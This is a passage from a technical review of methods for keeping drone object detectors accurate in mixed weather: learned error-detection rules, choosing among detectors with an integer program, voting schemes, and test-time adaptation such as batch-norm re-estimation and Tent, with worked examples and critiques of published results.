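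With $\epsilon = 0.1$, conditions C and D exceed the limit of 8 correct boxes. The algorithm adds A first. Suppose 4 wrong boxes and 1 correct one meet both A and B. Together the two conditions then flag 22 wrong boxes and 6 correct ones. This is within the limit, so the algorithm adds B and stops.

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 40 correct boxes and all four conditions fit. Suppose C shares 8 wrong boxes and 2 correct ones with A and B, while D shares none. The results are:

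| Rule | Wrong boxes discarded | Correct boxes discarded | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| A or B ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 22 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| A, B or C | 34 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| A, B, C or D ($\epsilon = 0.5$) | 35 | 31 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Condition D lowers both precision and recall, but the published algorithm still adds it because D catches one more error and stays within the limit $\epsilon$. The algorithm maximises the number of errors caught, which Xi and colleagues use to bound the gain in precision, rather than maximising precision directly. A large $\epsilon$ can therefore allow conditions that lower both measures.

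Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, object that DetRuleLearn targets the precision of a class when the actual task is to detect errors. Their replacement picks conditions to maximise the F1 of the error flags, counting each wrong prediction as something to find. They compared both methods with a neural network trained to predict errors, on three sets of real images:

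| F1 for finding errors (%) | Neural network | DetRuleLearn | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 80.2 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 69.0 | 72.8 | 77.8 |
| 36 OpenImage classes | 63.7 | 46.5 | 65.8 |

DetRuleLearn beat the neural network on two datasets and did much worse on the third, while the replacement did best on all three. The test images were held out and had no added shift. The classifiers gave each image a broad label and a narrow one, so a rule could flag the broad label "tank" as an error whenever the narrow label was not a type of tank. MDS-A's detectors give only one label per box, so rules cannot use this kind of contradiction.

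### When a condition helps

Let $s$ be the share of a class's predictions that a rule flags, and $c$ the share of the flagged predictions that are wrong. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, derive the exact effect of discarding them:

$$\text{change in precision} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl(c - (1-P)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss of recall} = (1-c)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

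For the rule with conditions A and B, $s = 0.28$ and $c = 22/28 = 0.79$. Precision rises by 0.15 and recall falls by 0.075, as in the table. Xi and colleagues had proved the same formula for recall, and Shakarian and colleagues show that neither result requires assuming independence.

Discarding the boxes a condition flags raises precision only if $c$, the fraction of those boxes that are wrong, is greater than $1-P$, the model's overall error rate. A condition can therefore stop helping after a shift even if its flagged boxes are wrong as often as before. If half of the flagged boxes are wrong, discarding them raises precision for a model with a 25% error rate but lowers it for one with a 60% error rate.

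The share of flagged boxes that are wrong can also change. A "nature" box with no green is suspicious in clear weather, but under heavy snow a correctly labelled tree may show no green, so the condition would flag correct boxes. A rule against pedestrians overlapping vehicles should depend less on the weather. Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if discarding the predictions it flags does not lower precision under any distribution of interest, and they expect contradictions between labels to qualify.

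The limit on lost recall also applies only to the data from which the algorithm learned the rule. Xi and colleagues tested the rule on GPS tracks of people walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train, and found that recall never fell by more than $\epsilon$ when the test data were similar to the training data. The formula does not guarantee the same limit in mixed weather, because $c$, $s$, $P$ and $R$ can all change.

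### Results on the mixed sets

Ngu and colleagues learned rules for each detector from its own training images, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, and discarded every box that the rules flagged. The table shows the scores before and after:

| Training weather | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.27 → 0.25 | 0.31 → 0.36 |
| None | 2 | 0.16 → 0.54 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
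| None | 3 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.35 → 0.30 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Snow | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Snow | 2 | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.26 → 0.25 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Snow | 3 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.56 |
| Dust | 1 | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| Dust | 2 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.25 → 0.24 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Dust | 3 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.43 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Maple leaves, rain, fog | 1, 2 and 3 | No change | No change | No change |

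Precision did not fall in any of the 18 combinations of detector and test set. But the detector trained without weather accounted for 85% of the total gain in precision and was the only one whose F1 improved. F1 fell slightly for the snow and dust detectors on Test Sets 1 and 3. Averaged over all 18 combinations, F1 rose by about 0.002.

Ngu and colleagues note that recall fell by much less than the 0.5 that $\epsilon$ allowed. The largest drop was 0.05. This is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it seems, because no detector had a recall above 0.26 on Test Set 2, so recall could not have fallen by 0.5 there.

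Given the number of objects in each test set, one can estimate how many boxes the rules discarded. The figures below are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. These estimates also assume the scores pool all four classes. Discarding boxes raises F1 only if the share of them that are wrong exceeds one minus half the current F1.

| Training weather, test set | Wrong boxes discarded | Correct boxes discarded | Share of discarded boxes that were wrong | Share needed to raise F1 | Share of all wrong boxes caught |
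|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 1 | 3,900 | 200 | 95% | 85% | 69% |
| None, 2 | 7,800 | 100 | 98% | 93% | 85% |
| None, 3 | 2,400 | 600 | 79% | 79% | 54% |
| Snow, 1 | 700 | 600 | 56% | 72% | 16% |
| Dust, 1 | 700 | 600 | 55% | 72% | 17% |

On Test Set 2, the detector trained without weather drew about 10,900 boxes, about 9,200 of them wrong. The rules removed most of the wrong boxes and very few correct ones. For the snow and dust detectors on Test Set 1, nearly half of the discarded boxes were correct. Precision still rose slightly, because more than half of the discarded boxes were wrong, compared with about 41% of all the boxes these detectors drew, but F1 did not.

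### Few errors to learn from

The rules may have done little for most detectors because they were learned from the detectors' own training images. A detector that has trained on the same 1,000 images 500 times probably makes few mistakes on them, so the algorithm has few wrong boxes to learn from. Those mistakes also all occur in one kind of weather. In an example from Arizona State University, a detector trained on snow may confuse falling maple leaves with pedestrians, but its training images contain few leaves that could reveal this error.

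Leiva and colleagues later got results that fit this explanation. They trained six newer detectors on the same weather types and replaced the hand-written conditions with learned ones:

1. For each detector and class, they grouped the features of the training boxes into three clusters and recorded the centre of each.
2. They described every box by its distances to all 12 centres (three for each of the four classes).
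3. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate from these distances how likely the box was to be wrong.
4. They gave DetRuleLearn a set of thresholds on this estimate as its candidate conditions.

On 15 mixed-weather test sets that extended the original three, an average of 74% of the boxes the random forests flagged were wrong, but the forests caught only 19% of the errors. That 19% is close to the 16% and 17% estimated above for the snow and dust detectors, although the detectors and conditions were different.

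The hand-written and learned conditions also flagged almost entirely different boxes. On Test Set 1, both flagged 405 boxes, the learned conditions alone flagged 3,347, and the hand-written ones alone flagged 4,921. Leiva and colleagues show examples of each kind catching errors that the other missed. Flagging a box when either kind flagged it still did not improve the final results of a system combining all six detectors, because it also discarded too many correct boxes.

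The detector trained without weather is an exception, since its rules caught most of its errors. One possible reason is that it drew thousands of boxes around leaves or other weather effects, which simple conditions on colour or overlap could flag. Ngu and colleagues don't report which conditions flagged errors, so this is a guess. They also don't explain why nothing changed for the maple, rain and fog detectors. Either the algorithm found no usable rules for them, or the conditions it chose almost never held for their boxes.

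### One run in one city

Ngu and colleagues' five-page position paper on MDS-A leaves out several checks that would help in judging the rules. The most important is a comparison with a plain confidence threshold. Most of the boxes drawn by a detector with a precision of 0.16 are wrong, and raising its confidence threshold might have removed many of the same boxes that the rules did. Softmax confidence has been hard to beat in larger comparisons, so it isn't clear that the rules add anything to it.

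The paper reports one value of $\epsilon$ and does not show how results vary across training runs. The gains for the detector trained without weather are probably too large to be chance, at least on Test Sets 1 and 2. The losses of 0.01 to 0.03 in F1 for the snow and dust detectors are less certain. Leiva and colleagues used the same architecture and training settings but a different rule for matching boxes to objects. Their best single detector scored 0.54 on Test Set 3, compared with 0.57 for the best in the original paper. Differences in evaluation alone may therefore change scores by as much as some of the reported effects.

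All the images come from one simulated city, so buildings, trees and cars look the same in training and testing apart from the weather. This favours hand-written conditions, because a typical vehicle size or shade of green remains valid. In a new city, these might need to be measured again, and a condition about streets would need a new street map. Leiva and colleagues give this as their reason for learning conditions from the detectors' features instead.

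### Objects the detector missed

Even perfect rules could not have repaired most of the damage on Test Set 2. With a perfect filter, precision is 1 and F1 becomes $2R/(1+R)$:

| Training weather, test set | F1 without rules | F1 with learned rules | F1 with a perfect filter | F1 in own weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| None, 2 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Snow, 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
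| Snow, 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

A perfect filter would have brought the snow detector's F1 on Test Set 1 almost back to its level in snow, so better rules could in principle help a lot. On Test Set 2, the main problem was that the detector missed or mislabeled about three quarters of the objects.

Xi and colleagues also proposed correction rules, which give a flagged prediction a new label. These can raise recall when the detector found an object but named it wrongly. The gains on their GPS tracks were small. Detection and correction together raised one model's accuracy from 0.747 to 0.760 and left another's unchanged at 0.755. Shakarian and colleagues give part of the reason, which is that relabelling can lower the precision of the new class even when the new label is the best single guess. For example, if 40% of the boxes flagged as wrong "construction" labels are really vehicles,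 and the detector's vehicle labels are normally right 60% of the time, relabelling all the flagged boxes as vehicles would lower the precision of the vehicle class.

Ngu and colleagues tested only detection rules, and a correction rule can only relabel a box the detector has already produced. Training the detector on some kind of weather made a bigger difference than adding rules. On Test Set 2, the detector trained on snow scored 0.32 without rules, while the one trained without weather scored 0.21 with them.

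## Adapting by choosing among models trained in different conditions

An operator who has several detectors, each trained in different weather, can adapt to new conditions without changing any weights. The system runs all the detectors on each image and selects which outputs to keep. Ngu and colleagues suggested using MDS-A to test such combinations.

It makes sense for the system to choose detectors separately for each class, since a detector that is unreliable on pedestrians may still recognise vehicles well. Six detectors and four classes give 24 yes-or-no decisions and about 16.8 million possible combinations.

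### Disagreement as a fault to explain

Leiva and colleagues published a method for making these decisions in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. It builds on consistency-based diagnosis, in which an engineer describes only how a system behaves when it works. If observations contradict this description, the engineer looks for a set of components whose failure would explain them. According to *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), Ray Reiter first formalised the approach, which can find faults that nobody modelled in advance. There may be several explanations for a contradiction. For example, if two thermometers in a room differ by ten degrees, either could be broken.

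Reasoning from observations to an explanation is called abduction. Here, the components are pairs of a model and a class, such as the snow detector's pedestrian labels, and a contradiction is an object with two different labels. The method uses three kinds of rule:

- **Error rules.** Each detector's learned rules flag some of its predictions as likely errors.
- **An assignment rule.** An object $\omega$ gets the label $c$ if some model $f_i$ predicts $c$, the system accepts that model for that class, and no error rule flags the prediction:

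$$\text{assign}(c,\omega) \leftarrow (f_i(\omega)=c) \wedge \text{accept}(i,c) \wedge \neg\,\text{error}(i,c,\omega).$$

- **A ban on double labels.** An object that is a vehicle cannot also be a pedestrian.

Accepting every pair usually breaks the ban for some objects, while accepting none produces no labels. The method therefore keeps as many assignments as possible while limiting conflicts to a share $\delta$ of them. Leiva and colleagues maximise assignments because they want high recall. They also assume that well-trained models are mostly right, so an explanation with fewer suspected errors is more plausible.

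### Two models and three objects

Suppose a snow detector and a rain detector look at the same scene:

| Object | Correct label | Snow detector | Rain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| 2 | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No box |
| 3 | Nature | Pedestrian | Nature |

There are four pairs to accept or reject, since each detector uses two labels. These are three of the options:

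| Accepted pairs | Assignments | Conflicts | Conflicts per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All except rain/nature | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All except snow/pedestrian | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With $\delta = 0.3$, the system accepts all four pairs, which leaves object 3 with two labels. A tie-breaker keeps the label with the higher confidence. With $\delta = 0.1$, the system has to reject a pair, and it rejects rain/nature because that keeps the most assignments. Object 3 is then wrongly labeled a pedestrian. Rejecting snow/pedestrian instead would have left only correct labels, but object 2 would have had no label.

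The ban on double labels shows that at least one of the two labels for object 3 is wrong, but not which one. An error rule can identify it. If a rule flags the snow detector's box around object 3 as too large for a pedestrian, the conflict disappears. The system can then accept all four pairs and label all three objects correctly, which neither detector did alone.

### The integer program

An integer program is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Let $p_{f,c,\omega}$ be 1 if model $f$ gives object $\omega$ the label $c$ and no error rule flags it. The solver chooses four sets of variables:

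- $a_{f,c}$ is 1 if it accepts model $f$ for class $c$.
- $X_{f,c,\omega}$ is 1 if it uses that model's prediction for object $\omega$.
- $A_{c,\omega}$ is 1 if object $\omega$ gets the label $c$.
- $K_{c,c',\omega}$ is 1 if object $\omega$ gets both $c$ and $c'$.

It maximises the number of assignments, $\sum_{\omega}\sum_{c} A_{c,\omega}$, under these constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
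| $X_{f,c,\omega} \le a_{f,c}$ | Only predictions from accepted pairs can count |
| $X_{f,c,\omega}\,p_{f,c,\omega} \le A_{c,\omega}$ | A prediction that counts assigns its label |
| $A_{c,\omega} \le \sum_f X_{f,c,\omega}\,p_{f,c,\omega}$ | Every label needs at least one such prediction |
| $A_{c,\omega} + A_{c',\omega} - 1 \le K_{c,c',\omega}$ | Two labels on one object make a conflict |
| $\sum_c A_{c,\omega} \ge 1$ | Every object gets at least one label |
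| $\sum K_{c,c',\omega} \le \delta \sum A_{c,\omega}$ | Conflicts stay within the budget |

This is the version in the August 2026 follow-up paper by Leiva and colleagues, with some symbols renamed. Its first constraint is an upper limit, so the solver can accept a pair and still leave out some of its predictions. In the example with $\delta = 0.1$, the solver could accept all four pairs and drop either label for object 3. Either choice keeps three assignments, so the objective value is the same. Replacing the first constraint with $X_{f,c,\omega} = a_{f,c}$ would make each decision apply to all of a pair's unflagged predictions, as the assignment rule requires.

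### The greedy alternative

Integer programs can take very long to solve, so Leiva and colleagues also give a greedy search. It goes through the pairs one at a time and tries several values of $\epsilon$ for each, where $\epsilon$ is the limit on lost recall that controls how many predictions the error rules flag. It picks the value that increases the total most without exceeding the budget, then adds the pair's remaining predictions. If no value works, it skips the pair. With 24 pairs and 11 values of $\epsilon$, this takes 264 checks.

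The search never undoes an earlier choice, so the order of the pairs can affect the result. In the example with $\delta$ = 0.1, if the search starts with rain/nature, it cannot add snow/pedestrian later unless an error rule removes the label for object 3. Without snow/pedestrian, object 2 has no label.

In the follow-up, the greedy search took 2 to 20 seconds per test set on ordinary processors, and the integer program took about 4 to 6 minutes. These times exclude running the detectors. A drone would have to run all six detectors on every image, which may take longer than either method.

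### Fifteen mixed-weather test sets

Leiva and colleagues extended MDS-A's three mixed test sets with 12 more for the AAAI paper. The names of the new sets indicate how many weather effects share the same intensity: one (UM), two (BM), most (MM) or all (AM). HUM has a single effect at high intensity. The six detectors again used the DeTR architecture. These are F1 scores, with the tie-breaker applied to both versions of the method:

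| Test set | Best single detector | Majority vote | Greedy search | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| MDS-A_2 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| UM_1 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| BM_1 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| MM_1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| AM_1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| HUM_1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

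The integer program beat the best single detector on every set, with an average F1 gain of about 13.6% in relative terms and about 0.05 in absolute terms. The relative figure gives a lot of weight to small improvements on hard sets. On AM_1, for example, F1 rose from 0.18 to 0.21, a relative gain of 17%.

The single-detector baseline has an advantage because it uses the test labels to identify the best detector. An operator who picked one of the six detectors at random would expect an F1 of about 0.35. The greedy search is less convincing, since it did worse than the best single detector on four sets and tied with it on three.

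Removing the tie-breaker lowered the greedy search's F1 by 10% to 17% but did not change any of the integer program's scores. Leiva and colleagues suggest that the integer program's solutions already had one label per object. This is hard to reconcile with the objective, which counts a second label on an object as an extra assignment, so an exact solver should keep both labels whenever two detectors disagree and the budget allows it.

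### Label Vector Pools and newer detectors

The August 2026 follow-up replaced the AAAI paper's hand-written error conditions with the learned distance conditions described above. Leiva and colleagues call a detector's stored cluster centres its Label Vector Pool, an idea they took from work on teaching CLIP new classes over time. Each of the six detectors has its own pool because they learned their features separately, so distances in one detector's feature space can't be compared with distances in another's.

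The new detectors use a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. The best single detector averaged an F1 of 0.55 over the 15 sets, up from 0.42 in the AAAI paper. The scoring also changed, so better detectors may not explain the whole increase. Of the original three sets, MDS-A_2 was the hardest in the AAAI paper (the best detector's F1 was 0.33) and the easiest in the follow-up (0.72). A change in the sets' numbering could explain this, but Leiva and colleagues do not mention one.

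Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes and 40 are wrong. The learned error detection rules average 74% precision and 19% recall, so they would flag about 10 boxes, of which 7 or 8 are wrong. Removing the flagged boxes would lower the error rate from 40% to about 36%, so most of the errors would remain when the system decides which pairs to accept.

Precision and recall varied between detectors. The detector trained without weather had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.25, while the one trained on snow had 0.61 and 0.13. Detectors that cope better with mixed weather may make errors that are harder to recognise from their features, but six detectors are too few to establish this.

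Replacing the hand-written conditions with learned ones changed the final F1 by less than 0.002 on the sets where Leiva and colleagues compared them. They conclude that the system no longer needs knowledge of the scene. But the change could also be this small because neither set of rules affects the final labels much. Running the integer program with no error rules would help distinguish between these explanations.

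### Four ways to count votes

In the AAAI paper, majority voting did far worse than an average single detector. In the follow-up, the best form of voting did about as well as the integer program on the unaltered test sets, with an average F1 of 0.636 against 0.632.

The definition of a majority vote probably explains part of this change. The AAAI paper describes the vote only as choosing the most common class across models. This leaves open what happens when some detectors miss the object, which is common in bad weather. The follow-up tests four definitions, and the table applies each one to an object that two of the six detectors find and label "vehicle":

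| Voting rule | Treatment of detectors that miss the object | Result in the example | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Ignores them, and settles ties by confidence | Vehicle | 0.64 |
| Plurality without a tie-breaker | Ignores them | Vehicle | 0.63 |
| Quorum | Requires at least four detectors to find the object | No label | 0.46 |
| Strict | Counts each as a vote for "no detection" | No label | 0.46 |

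The best and worst voting rules differ by 0.18, more than three times the average gain over a single detector in the AAAI paper. Quorum and strict voting both scored slightly below the average single detector's 0.48. They discard objects that only a few detectors detect, which are the objects that make using several detectors useful.

Another reason to doubt the AAAI paper's voting scores is that they don't fit the follow-up's definition of accuracy, $F_1/(2-F_1)$, which can never be higher than F1. On MDS-A_1, voting has an accuracy of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.28. The AAAI paper's scores for single detectors and for its own method do fit the formula to within rounding. Leiva and colleagues may have computed F1 differently for the votes, perhaps by averaging over classes.

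Converting the voting accuracies back with the formula gives an average F1 of about 0.29 instead of 0.20. This is still well below the integer program's 0.47, so the original conclusion holds for that form of voting. This comparison does not show that the method would have beaten a plurality vote on the same detectors.

The integer program and plurality voting also have similar aims. Both keep objects that only one or two detectors found and must settle disagreements about the rest. A method that only selects among existing predictions cannot recover an object that no detector labelled correctly. Leiva and colleagues calculated the resulting upper limit on F1, and both methods came fairly close to it.

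The integer program may still be worth the extra computation if some detectors are compromised. When Leiva and colleagues falsified some of the detectors' labels, the integer program generally lost less accuracy than voting.

### Real images from DroneVehicle

The follow-up also includes a test on real photographs from DroneVehicle, a dataset of 28,439 pairs of colour and infrared images taken by drones over urban and suburban areas. Leiva and colleagues trained one detector on 2,000 colour images and another on the matching infrared ones. They tested both on 250 colour and 250 infrared images of different places, so half the test images were of the kind each detector was trained on. Neither learned to find vans or freight cars, which left three usable classes.

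| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour detector | 0.841 | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality vote | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Quorum vote (both detectors must find the object) | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| Integer program or greedy search | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |

The method did not beat the infrared detector. The two detectors almost never gave different labels to the same object (the inconsistency rate was 0.0002), so the method had almost nothing to resolve and gave nearly the same result as the plurality vote.

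Combining the detectors found more objects than the infrared detector alone, but precision fell from 0.871 to 0.792. Unlike the main experiments on MDS-A, this test counted boxes that matched no real object as errors. Banning double labels cannot remove such a box when only one detector draws it, because no other label conflicts with it. Maximising the number of assignments also favours keeping it.

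This test is narrow, with only two detectors and three classes, and Leiva and colleagues describe it as a hard case for their method. It still shows that models trained on different data do not necessarily disagree. The method needs models that disagree often and a way to tell which one is right.

### Linking boxes with the correct answers

To identify a disagreement between two detectors about an object, the system must first match their boxes for that object. On MDS-A, Leiva and colleagues used the annotators' boxes to do this matching.

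The AAAI paper matched each real object with the first box from each detector that overlapped it with an IoU above 0.9. This threshold is very strict. A box 20 pixels wide passes if it is shifted sideways by 1 pixel (an IoU of 0.905) but fails if it is shifted by 2 (0.818). If no detector had a box that passed, the object was given the remaining box with the highest IoU. Such an object has only one candidate label, so there is no disagreement to resolve, and the box that supplied the label was chosen using the ground-truth box.

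The follow-up uses a more common limit of 0.5 and takes each detector's best-fitting box regardless of its label, which still requires the real boxes. According to the main text, Leiva and colleagues then removed the unmatched boxes, but according to the supplementary material, they kept them as separate objects, so it is not entirely clear how they handled these boxes in the published scores.

Removing unmatched boxes can change which method looks best, because combining six detectors also combines their false boxes. In an invented example with 100 real objects, a single detector finds 60, labels 55 correctly and draws 10 boxes around nothing. The six together find 80 and label 72 correctly, but they draw 60 boxes around nothing if no two false boxes coincide.

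| | F1 without the unmatched boxes | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Six detectors combined | 0.80 | 0.60 |

This is an extreme case, since some weather effects probably cause several detectors to make errors in the same place. But it shows that a gain measured after removing the unmatched boxes may shrink or reverse when those boxes are included.

### Settings chosen on the test sets

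Leiva and colleagues tried 11 values of $\delta$ from 0.01 to 1. For the greedy search, they also tried 11 values of $\epsilon$. The integer program performed best on MDS-A_1 with $\delta$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and $\epsilon$ between 0.1 and 0.5. They found these ranges on the test sets, and the AAAI paper describes no separate images for choosing the settings.

The highest of many test scores tends to be somewhat better than what the same settings would achieve on new images. This could easily account for the gain of 0.01 on MDS-A_1. It is less likely to explain the gains of 0.08 to 0.12 on the UM and HUM sets, especially since a fairly wide range of settings worked well on the set that the AAAI paper shows in detail. A fairer test could use the existing data by choosing $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ on 14 of the 15 sets and testing them on the remaining one, leaving out each set in turn.

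### Requirements for a deployed system

A drone in mixed weather would have to link the detectors' boxes by comparing them with each other. A simple rule would be to treat two boxes as the same object if their IoU is at least 0.5, but this can give contradictory answers. For example, suppose three boxes are each 10 pixels wide, and each is shifted 2.5 pixels to the right of the one before. Neighboring boxes have an IoU of 0.6, but the first and third have an IoU of only 0.33. The system would need a further rule to decide whether the boxes show one object or two.

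Linking errors would also affect the optimisation. If the system fails to link a "pedestrian" box and a "nature" box around the same tree, it treats them as two objects with one label each. It then counts two assignments and no conflict, so the failure looks like an improvement. Wrongly linking two neighbouring objects creates a conflict between two correct labels.

The system would also need a way to reject boxes that contain no object, which the follow-up leaves to future work. Requiring a second detector to confirm each box is an obvious option, but it lowers recall. On DroneVehicle, the quorum vote had higher precision than the plurality vote (0.962 against 0.785) but lower recall (0.484 against 0.588). A confidence threshold for boxes that only one detector draws might lose fewer real objects, although confidence is less reliable after a shift.

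Finally, the operator would have to fix $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ before seeing any labels from the new conditions. The operator could choose them using images of simulated mixed weather, if the detectors disagree about those images about as often as they will in use. Once the boxes are linked, the operator can check this without labels, because disagreement depends only on the detectors' predictions.

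## Adapting by updating a model on unlabelled test images

Updating a detector's weights might recover a vehicle that several detectors all missed, because the updated detector computes new features and draws new boxes. Choosing among the original detectors' outputs cannot recover that vehicle. Without labels, an adaptation method can measure how the model's features have moved, treat the model's own predictions as labels, or train on a side task whose answers come from the images themselves. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers.

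### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each feature in a standard range. For a feature value $x$, the layer outputs

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. In use, the network normally keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training images, which may not fit foggy ones.

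Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear images, where a car gives a value of 9 and empty road a value of 3. Fog then halves the contrast and adds a constant, so every value $x$ becomes $0.5x + 4$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the layer's outputs are:

| Images | Statistics used | Car | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear (mean 5, standard deviation 2) | 2 | −1 |
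| Foggy | Clear (mean 5, standard deviation 2) | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Foggy | Foggy (mean 6.5, standard deviation 1) | 2 | −1 |

Measuring the mean and standard deviation on foggy images needs no labels. Normalizing with these statistics restores the original outputs exactly here, because the fog changed every value by the same linear formula.

Two papers from 2020 proposed this for corrupted images at about the same time. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) uses only the new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix the source statistics $\mu_s$ with the statistics $\mu_t$ of a batch of $n$ test images:

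$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t,$$

and likewise for the variance. The developer chooses $N$, the number of images that the source statistics count for. With $N = 16$ and a batch of 8, the test images get a third of the weight.

ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7% to 71.4% after adaptation on a single test image, and to 62.2% with all images of the same corruption. One image supplies many values because the layer averages over positions in the image. Without the source statistics, adaptation needed about 8 images to improve on the unadapted model.

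The method assumes that the images in a batch share one systematic shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruption types and severities, it barely reduced the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. It also assumes that the features the network needs are still present and only their statistics have shifted. On the deliberately difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99%. The method also gave no gain for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, perhaps because corruption did not shift their feature statistics much.

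### Entropy minimisation

Once the statistics fit the new images, the model's predictions can guide further changes. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_c$ is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For two classes, probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) have an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.325. An update that lowers entropy therefore makes the prediction more certain, whether or not the favoured class is correct. If the correct class is the one at 0.4, an update from the first prediction to the second lowers its probability to 0.1.

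This can still help because the update changes parameters that all images share. Suppose, as in the earlier example with cars and trucks, that the raw score for "car" exceeds the one for "truck" by $4u$. Fog has lowered $u$ in three images, and the only thing the method can change is a shift $\beta$ that it adds to $u$ in every image. The last column shows how strongly each image's entropy pushes $\beta$ up or down:

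| Image | $u$ | Prediction | Confidence | Push on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.4 | Car | 0.83 | +0.89 |
| Car 2 | −0.1 | Truck (wrong) | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| Truck | −1.6 | Truck | 0.998 | −0.04 |

The average push is +0.16. A step of that size raises $u$ for car 2 to 0.06, and the prediction becomes correct. An update on car 2 alone would have moved it further into the truck region.

Entropy minimisation thus relies on the model being right often enough, especially on its more confident predictions, for updates towards correct classes to outweigh updates towards wrong ones. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) found in *Tent* that lower-entropy predictions did have lower error rates on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

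### One Tent update

Tent combines the two ideas. It re-estimates the normalisation statistics on each test batch and lowers the entropy by changing only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters:

```
input: a batch of B test images, a learning rate η

for each normalisation layer, from first to last:
    μ, σ   ← mean and standard deviation of its inputs over the batch
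    output ← γ · (input − μ) / σ + β

p[i] ← softmax of the raw class scores for image i
return the most probable class for each image

H ← −(1/B) · Σ_i Σ_c p[i,c] · ln p[i,c]
γ ← γ − η · ∂H/∂γ        (in every normalisation layer)
β ← β − η · ∂H/∂β        (all other weights stay fixed)
```

The model makes its predictions for each batch before it is updated, so a change learned from one batch only affects the next. This avoids a second pass through the network.

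Re-estimating the statistics alone gave an average error of 49.9% on ImageNet-C, and Tent gave 44.0%. Re-estimating the statistics made the features of corrupted images more like those of clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean features, but closer to those of a model tuned with the correct labels. When Wang and colleagues used Tent to update all the weights, it never improved on the original model.

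Tent failed when the initial predictions were mostly wrong. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on photographed house numbers, and Tent raised it to 79.8%. When the classifier was trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits, Tent lowered the error from 18.2% to 10.0%.

A solution with low entropy is also not necessarily accurate. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran another entropy-based method, DeYO, five times on the same blurred images, adapting to one image at a time and changing only the random seed between runs. Final entropy varied only from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy was only 34.6% accurate. To address this, they adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters, push the copies apart during adaptation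 and average their predictions.

Entropy minimisation can also reinforce missed detections. If a detector gives a vehicle hidden by fog a probability of 0.9 for "no object", lowering the entropy of that prediction makes the detector more certain that nothing is there. The detector would recover the vehicle only if clearer predictions elsewhere in the batch changed the shared parameters in a way that helped detect it.

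### Small batches and uneven class mixes

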